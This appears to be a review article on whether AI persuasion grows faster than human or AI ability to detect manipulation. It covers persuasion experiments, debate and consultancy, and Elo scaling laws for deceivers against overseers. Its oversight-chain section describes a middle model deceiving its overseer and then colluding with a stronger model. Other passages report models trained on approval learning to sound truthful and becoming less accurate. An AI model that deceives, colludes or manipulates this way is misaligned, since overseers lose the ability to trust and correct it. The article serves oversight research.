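# Does AI Get Better at Persuading Faster Than Anyone Gets Better at Detecting Manipulation?

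## What it means for persuasion to outpace detection

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the best of these systems now shift opinions further in text conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers can. The audience for an AI's argument may be a voter, a shopper, a researcher checking an AI's work, or another AI model, and each has to decide what to believe. If AI gets better at arguing every year while its audience gets no better at judging arguments, a convincing argument will no longer be a sign of truth.

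Suppose a listener is convinced by 80% of arguments for true claims and 40% of arguments for false ones. If a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, the listener, once convinced, should put its chance of being true at two in three, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). If a better persuader raises both figures to 95%, the listener is convinced more often, but the chance that a convincing claim is true drops to one in two, the same as before the listener heard the argument.

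The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were close to that position. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05, where 0 means no relation) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues say that whether safeguards can keep pace with persuasive capability is among the most important questions their results raise. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons why people care: persuasive AI could threaten elections, and an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could persuade people to act for it.

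### Where the worry comes from

In an early statement of the problem, the 2021 post *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued mainly that training a model to persuade costs less than training it to explain things correctly. To train a persuasive model, a developer can pay ordinary people to chat with it and then ask whether they changed their minds. Barnes reckoned that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations, which costs far more per example. A company may also build a persuasive model unintentionally if it trains on customer approval, since customers tend to approve of hearing what they already think.

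Barnes had doubts of her own. She argued that evolution should have weeded out people who were easy to manipulate, so few simple tricks should remain, and that what people profess right after a chat is a poor guide to what they will believe next month. She gave a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called such numbers "very made-up". To meet her standard, the AI had to have an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source of information, even after a warning that it might lie. She guessed that the whole threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard one, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. She listed four defences, and the two that excited her most both depend on detection. Society could learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and AI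 filters could do the same for individuals.

The forecast that most people quote came later, on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", and that this might lead to strange outcomes. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it for Fox News the following week. Altman was comparing persuasion with general intelligence and said nothing about the audience, so one could accept his forecast and still expect detection to keep up. Barnes's point about training signals that are easy or hard to obtain comes closer to explaining why it might not.

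### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* here means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. For example, a friend persuades you if they get you to go to the dentist by describing what an untreated abscess does.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning, or exploiting weaknesses in it. A street fundraiser who hands you a small gift before asking for money is mildly manipulating you. The fundraiser hasn't lied, but the gift makes you feel obliged to give, when your decision should depend on the charity's merits.

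*Deception* covers any action or statement, whether true or false, that is meant to produce a false belief. For example, a man selling a used car might say that it passed its inspection in March but not mention that the gearbox failed in April. Everything he says is true, but the buyer comes to believe the car is sound.

Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as the broad class and divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The study also separates harm in the process (subverting someone's reasoning) from harm in the outcome (a worse decision), since a manipulative attempt can fail. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language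 Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that other researchers reserve "persuasion" for the honest kind, but they doubt that a clear line exists, giving the selective use of facts as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the distinction as contentious in practice.

To measure how well anyone spots misleading messages, an experimenter has to know which messages are misleading. That is easy when a claim is false or when the experimenter has given the AI a hidden goal, but very hard when every fact is true and only the selection of facts is slanted.

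The words "meant to" are also hard to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this. One is to ignore intention and count any output that leaves people with false beliefs as deception, but this treats honest mistakes the same as lies. The other is to judge by behaviour, so that a system deceives strategically if it can produce the true answer but produces a misleading one when rewarded or instructed to. Many experiments avoid the problem because a human told the model to mislead.

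### Detection, resistance and discernment

*Detection* means distinguishing misleading or manipulative communication from honest communication. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a direct test in which researchers had a chatbot push sponsored products and then asked shoppers which ones it had promoted. Fewer than one in five shoppers could identify them.

*Resistance* means being moved less by a message, whether or not it is honest. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a short warning that chatbots may have motives to persuade, and the warning cut attitude change roughly in half. Every chatbot in those experiments was trying to persuade, so the result cannot show whether the warning would also make people less responsive to honest and accurate advice, a question Orchinik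 and Rand leave for future work.

*Discernment* means being persuaded less by misleading messages than by accurate ones. Researchers often measure it as the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. The hypothetical readers below show why resistance to persuasion is a poor substitute for discernment.

| Reader | Believes true claims | Believes false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
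| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| More suspicious of everything | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| More discerning | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Disbelieves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A study that measures only belief in falsehoods can't distinguish readers who have become more discerning from readers who have become more suspicious of everything. A reader who disbelieved every item would get the best score, even if they couldn't tell true items from false ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure the ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the theory to false news.

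The same thing happens to machines. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught the model Gemini 2.5 Flash the persuasion strategies common in misinformation and had it rate how believable claims were. Its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. It had learned to treat rhetoric as a sign of falsehood, though true claims use rhetoric too. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew well beyond its original size.

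*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people already rate true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They also lean slightly towards disbelief (0.32). But fact-checkers had already shown the false items to be false, and a headline cannot answer objections as a chatbot can.

### Level and growth

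"Persuasion is outpacing detection" can mean that persuaders are ahead today (a gap in level) or that they gain more than detectors from each improvement in the underlying AI (a gap in growth). Persuaders can gain more from each improvement even while detectors are still ahead.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had many models of different strengths play attacker and overseer against one another. They scored each role from wins and losses, using Elo ratings as in chess, and plotted the scores against the models' general ability. The height of each line shows the level of skill, and its slope shows how fast skill grows with general ability. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the code, the inspectors' line started higher, but the attackers' line rose more steeply, mainly because stronger models more often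 wrote a flaw that worked at all. In Mafia, a party game about finding the hidden killer, the detecting side's line was steeper.

Under these conditions, a lead can disappear quickly. If the overseer is 200 points ahead and the attacker gains three points for every two the overseer gains, the attacker catches up once the overseer has gained 400 points.

Most studies measure only the current level of persuasion and detection, by testing a few current models on one audience and reporting which side won. Estimating growth requires repeating the same test with weaker and stronger models on both sides, which is expensive and less common. Even a good estimate of growth per unit of ability doesn't predict what will happen in a given year. If persuaders use the newest model and a platform screens messages with a cheap old one, detection can fall behind in practice even if it improves more than persuasion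 per unit of ability.

### Three kinds of detector

The answer also depends on who is doing the detecting.

A model used to detect manipulation improves with every generation and can read every message without tiring. It may be the same model as the persuader, in which case any gain in capability helps with both tasks, and it is an open question which it helps more.

People without detection tools don't get better at spotting manipulation when a lab releases a new model. Practice and education help somewhat, but people's ability changes little on the timescale of AI development. Whether persuasion outpaces unaided detection therefore depends on whether newer models mislead in ways that are harder to notice.

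A person who uses a model to help detect manipulation gets better at it as the model improves, up to a point. *LLM Wardens* (2026), for example, describes a second model that monitors a user's conversation with a possibly untrustworthy AI on the user's behalf. Its warnings help only to the extent that the user heeds them, and a user who heeds every warning is now trusting the second model instead.

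Early results suggest that these detectors do not always improve together. Guo and colleagues' briefing improved a language model's discernment considerably, while the average gain among people was too small to distinguish from chance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which human judges became more accurate after following an argument between two AIs and weaker models mostly did not. Neither result supports a conclusion about detection in general.

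### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Detection also matters in AI development because much training relies on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful.

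*Scalable oversight* means using weaker humans or models to supervise stronger AI systems. It remains mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

The experiments share a basic design. A *judge*, human or model, has to choose the right answer to a question after stronger systems argue about it. The judge is at a disadvantage because it either has not read the relevant text or is a weaker model. The researchers know the right answer and measure how often the judge chooses it.

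Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed *debate*, which runs as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

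In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start, but only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than survey every possible destination.

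A second example shows how a weak judge could catch a lie about a million numbers by checking only one of them. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which is too many for the judge to count by hand. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

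It works because the question breaks neatly into parts and Bob plays well, and neither is guaranteed in everyday arguments. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

The comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberate worst case of training on human approval. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a baseline in which the judge answers alone. Ideally a protocol should beat that baseline too, because otherwise hearing the argument did not help the judge.

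In consultancy the judge has to do all the detection, so a more persuasive AI should make the results worse. In debate an equally skilled opponent does some of the detection, and greater skill helps the judge if it improves refutation at least as much as it improves lying. Michael and colleagues saw signs of both effects: when skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, judges did better in debate and worse in consultancy. But the judge still has to recognise a good refutation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that a human judge will be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are too complex for the judge to reason through, and at that point a second debater adds persuasion without helping the judge detect the lie.

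## A mathematical model of persuaders against detectors

Comparing the growth of persuasion with the growth of detection requires a common scale, such as the Elo ratings that Engels and colleagues gave to attackers and overseers. Their attacker, called Houdini, tries to deceive the overseer, called the Guard.

### Two ratings for each model

Each model has two ratings: E_G for its skill as an overseer and E_H for its skill as a deceiver. (Researchers have also rated models on both skills in the game Among Us.) When an overseer meets a deceiver, the overseer's chance of winning is

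p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by 10, so a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess. To find the ratings, Engels and colleagues recorded how often each overseer beat each deceiver, then calculated the ratings that best fitted those results.

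They measured a model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected each rating to follow a three-part curve as general ability rises. A model below some minimum ability can't play the game at all, so its rating stays flat. Above the minimum, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points, called the slope, to the rating. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows and the curve goes flat again, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

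They checked this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by raising the count to 1, then to 6, 11 and 16 on later turns. Each AI model wrote a program to play the game, and the ratings followed the predicted curve. They were flat for the weakest models, rose for those in the middle, and were flat again once models had found the winning strategy.

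The upper plateau matters because it could end a race that would last longer if it depended only on the slopes. If words can move people only so far, persuaders will eventually reach that limit and detectors can catch up. But detectors may have a limit too. If a message contains only true facts and is slanted by what it omits, even a very able reader may not find enough clues in it to detect the slant without other sources.

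### Comparing two slopes

Between the plateaus, the side with the steeper slope gains on the other. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today and both then switch to a model with 400 more points of general ability.

| Overseer's slope | Deceiver's slope | Overseer's rating rises by | Deceiver's rating rises by | Overseer now wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
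| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 400 | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 91% |

A second upgrade of the same size would raise the 76% to 91% and lower the 24% to 9%. So if one side keeps improving modestly faster than the other, the contest becomes lopsided.

The slopes also determine how much an overseer must improve to catch up after a deceiver upgrades. Suppose the deceiver gains 400 points of general ability while the overseer stays the same. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the deceiver's is 0.5, the deceiver's rating rises by 200, and the overseer needs 200 points of general ability to catch up. If the slopes are swapped, the deceiver's rating rises by 400 and the overseer needs 800 points. A platform could therefore use a somewhat older model than the persuader's as its detector in the first case, but would need a much better one in the second.

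### Results in Mafia and debate

Engels and colleagues ran their main experiments between February and April 2025, with 14 models and four games.

In Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, one player is secretly the killer and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseers. Each night the killer eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability. The villagers' ratings rose more steeply, perhaps partly because an upgrade benefits five villagers but only one killer. Engels and colleagues caution that other line-ups, such as two killers or players of mixed ability, could change the slopes.

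The debate game had three rounds, with the judge as the overseer and the debaters as the deceivers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues call the debate result very promising for oversight. They also say that a flat line for the debaters is to be expected, since debaters compete with each other. A more capable model argues better for both the false answer and the true one, and the two gains roughly cancel. The flat line is therefore poor evidence that more capable models are no more persuasive. A chatbot that talks to a voter or a shopper usually has no opponent to cancel its gain. The rising line for judges is more informative,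 though it rests on only 20 questions from each set.

In the game about hidden flaws in code, the attackers had the steeper slope. No single slope therefore describes detection in general, and results from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Oversight in a chain

The slopes compare players who improve together, but in scalable oversight the overseer is usually weaker than the model it oversees. One proposed remedy is to have a trusted model oversee one that is slightly stronger. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next, and so on up to the model they want to control. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step.

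Suppose both slopes are 1 and the model at the top has 400 more points of general ability than the trusted model at the bottom. Suppose also that the bottom model's rating as an overseer equals the top model's rating as a deceiver.

1. With one step, the bottom model oversees the top model directly and succeeds 50% of the time.
2. With two steps, a middle model sits 200 points above the bottom one. As a deceiver it is 200 points weaker than the top model, so the bottom model catches it 76% of the time.
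3. The middle model then oversees the top one. As an overseer it is 200 points better than the bottom model was, so it also succeeds 76% of the time.
4. Both steps succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time.

Adding more steps to the chain soon stops helping. A three-step chain succeeds 56% of the time and a ten-step chain only 31%, because each added step can fail.

The example favors the overseer because it assumes that a model 400 points weaker can match the deceiver. An overseer of equal general ability would then be 400 points ahead. Suppose instead that an overseer and a deceiver of equal general ability are evenly matched. Direct oversight across the same gap then succeeds 9% of the time, and a two-step chain succeeds 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, so a chain can help only when overseers already have an advantage.

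Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in debate, and about 10% in each of the other two games. These estimates use the slopes and starting levels from their games and the best number of steps for each. The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

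The Mafia figure is low despite the villagers' steeper slope because a steep slope helps only as the overseer's own ability rises, and here the overseer starts 400 points behind. The chain lets later overseers benefit from the steeper slope, but it also adds links that can fail. The estimates get worse as the gap widens. Beyond about 1,000 points they approach zero, except in debate, where they settle near the 50% expected from guessing.

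Multiplying the chances assumes that the links are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. If the middle model wins its overseer's trust by deception, it may then help the top model instead of exposing it. They also point out that oversight may have to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a 1% chance of failure and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls to about half after 69 rounds.

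### How much weight the estimates can bear

The success rates come from extending straight lines well past the data. The 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so no two were more than 274 points apart, let alone 400 or 1,000. The estimates also assume that neither side plateaus.

The Arena score is a debatable measure of general ability. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). They may well vote for what they like rather than what is correct. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often on a similar French site. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the new ranking was no better as a guide to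 capability. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores based on Arena votes and an index of benchmark results across 106 models. Arena also tells companies when testing of their models begins and under what alias, which may make the rankings easier to manipulate (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025).

The score also separates today's strongest models poorly. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". On 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so by the Elo formula the leader would win about 55% of votes between the two. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company.

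This probably affects the comparison of slopes less than one might think, because both lines use the same horizontal axis. If Arena scores compress differences among strong models, both slopes look steeper than they should, but their order doesn't change. Random error in the scores would flatten both lines in about the same proportion. This reasoning doesn't extend to the success rates at a gap of 400, which depend on what 400 points means. A subtler problem is that pleasing a voter may have more in common with persuading people than with catching liars. If so, the score partly measures persuasion, though it is supposed to be neutral between the two skills.

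The age of the models is a bigger concern, because the most capable one in the study was a version of ChatGPT-4o and slopes can change outside the measured range. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) compares a model's size with the effort needed to keep a particular fault below a fixed level. If that effort has several components that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing one can be a small part of the total in small models and most of it in large ones. Canale proves that a curve fitted to small models will then underestimate the growth in large ones. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct risky attitudes the models expressed grew more slowly than model size overall, but nearly as fast at the top of the range. Deception may likewise draw on several skills, and the 2025 models could have been too weak to reveal the one that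 grows fastest.

Another assumption is that models with greater general ability are better at detection. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tested ten models in 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia. Three players remain when discussion begins: the killer, a detective who knows who the killer is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as chance. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any of the three roles.

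Costa and Vicente also propose a different formula, which gives each model scores for deceiving (m), disclosing the truth (d) and detecting (v). It sets the log-odds that the killer wins equal to v × (m − d). They tested it on combinations of players they had left out of the fitting, and its error was 77% lower than that of always predicting an even chance.

In the Elo formula a better overseer always wins more often, but in this one a higher detection score helps only if the truthful player is the better speaker. If the truthful player's score d exceeds the killer's score m by 1, raising the detection score v from 1 to 2 cuts the killer's chance of winning from 27% to 12%. If m exceeds d by 1, the same change raises it from 73% to 88%. Costa and Vicente call v detection, but it is closer to responsiveness to argument, which makes a listener easier to inform and also easier to fool. If real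 listeners are like this, helping honest speakers make their case may matter more than training the audience.

Finally, the models in all of these games were playing roles. Engels and colleagues instructed the deceivers to deceive. They note that models trained to behave adversarially would make a more realistic test, but they could not train many of the models they used because those were proprietary.

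### When manipulation is rare

Most ordinary messages are honest, and a detector has to find the manipulative ones without accusing honest senders. The games also leave out this problem, because Mafia always has a killer and a debate always has one side defending the wrong answer.

Suppose that 1 message in 100 is manipulative and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 messages:

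| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of message, but there are 99 times as many honest messages. A person who receives these alarms would soon learn to ignore them.

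Reducing false alarms makes a detector's alarms much more reliable than catching more manipulation does. Suppose 1 message in 100 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of honest messages. If it caught every manipulative message instead, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% but flagged only 1% of honest messages, about 48% would be correct. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calculates the same figure for a detector of AI-generated images and video. If only 1 message in 1,000 were manipulative, the false alarm rate would also have to fall tenfold, to 0.1%, or the large majority of alarms would again be wrong.

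A detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of honest and manipulative messages is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose that evaluators of a defence should state how common attacks are and report what share of its interventions would be justified at that rate. They also want evaluators to report how many honest interactions go undisturbed, since a system could stop nearly every attack by interrupting every conversation.

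In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested AI judges on ten kinds of hidden influence, including covert advertising and invented consensus. The test was easier than real life because each manipulative answer showed its agenda openly in a single reply. Even so, they found that if manipulation were rare, the judges would either overwhelm human auditors with false alarms or miss the cases that mattered. Neither more capable judges nor judges that reason before answering solved this problem.

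A persuader doesn't have to sort honest messages from dishonest ones, and it can try again. If a detector stops 90% of manipulative messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of seven gets through is 52%. But a detector's alarms are more reliable when manipulation is more common. If this detector also flagged 10% of honest messages, and 1 message in 5 were manipulative, 69% of its alarms would be correct.

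## Experiments on how persuasive AI is and what makes it more so

Researchers run experiments on people to measure how far an AI moves their opinions, because games between models show only which side wins. Most of these experiments share a design.

### The standard design

1. A participant reads a statement, such as "The government should invest in high-speed rail", and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
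2. At random, the participant gets either a chat with an AI that argues for the statement or a control chat about something unrelated.
3. The participant rates the statement again.

The *persuasive effect* is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the first group finishes at 58 and the control group at 46, the effect is 12 points. Researchers need the control group because people give slightly different answers the second time whatever happens in between.

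An effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points or that one person in five moved 60.

### Scale, training and prompting

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

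| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, within chance |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
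| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The gain from size is an average over models whose training computation varied by a factor of more than 10,000. The gain was slightly higher, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference (0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85).

The likely reason is *post-training*, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text, and which each company does differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably several times larger.

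Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much the participant's opinion would move. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the opinion change produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

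Training on participants' reported opinions is essentially the cheap method that Barnes warned about in 2021.

The instructions given to the model also mattered. The researchers tried eight, including to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, and to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than the bare instruction.

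Personalisation, which many people worry about, did little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine more facts, such as age and political party. No method of using this information increased persuasion by more than a point.

How much model size adds to persuasiveness may also depend on the format. Bocconi University describes an earlier study, without back-and-forth conversation, in which modest open models rivalled both humans and the leading models of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that size matters more in conversation than in single messages.

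### A conflicting result on training

In October 2026 a smaller experiment gave nearly the opposite answer about which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Each participant read neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

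- The first version had trained on conspiracy websites. The researchers did this because the original model kept refusing to write persuasively.
- The second had then trained on a collection of persuasive arguments.
- The third had also gone through preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of arguments and trains it to favour the more persuasive one.

Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version. Preference optimisation added only 0.03. GPT-4's texts changed readers' attitudes no more than the neutral texts did.

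Imitation worked for Dalmiere and colleagues, but learning which of several texts persuades best did not. Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite. The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models had already learned from 100,000 ordinary dialogues, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues' model came straight from training on conspiracy websites and had more to gain from good examples. Dalmiere and colleagues also point out that their preference pairs came from the same collection as the imitation examples, so their model may have had little left to learn from preference training. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, learned from tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

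GPT-4's poor result is harder to explain, because a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' results deserve more weight because their sample was about 90 times larger and they registered their plans in advance, which Dalmiere and colleagues did not. Both studies still found that some form of targeted training makes a small, cheap model considerably more persuasive.

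### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the successful changes increased the number of factual claims in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all their conditions.

They then had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and confirmed on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose:

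- The instruction to use facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- That version of GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version that it out-persuaded.
- The reward model made open models 2.2 points less accurate. Imitation training, which hadn't made them more persuasive, made them 4.9 points more accurate.

Size was an exception. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

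The falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims apparently gets more of them wrong. Since a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, training a model on attitude change alone does nothing to keep it accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in their experiments. For people who initially disagreed, they estimate an effect of 26.5 points. About 30% of the claims made under these conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

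### AI against skilled humans

Those experiments compared AI systems with one another. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with a person or with a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers didn't tell them which. In the first three experiments, on UK policy, the models followed the instruction to argue with facts and evidence.

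| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more for each conversation in which they did well. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

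Even the most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

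The last two rows of the table understate how much the gap changed. The 4.1-point lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads pool three experiments. In the first experiment alone, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

### Speed and length

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

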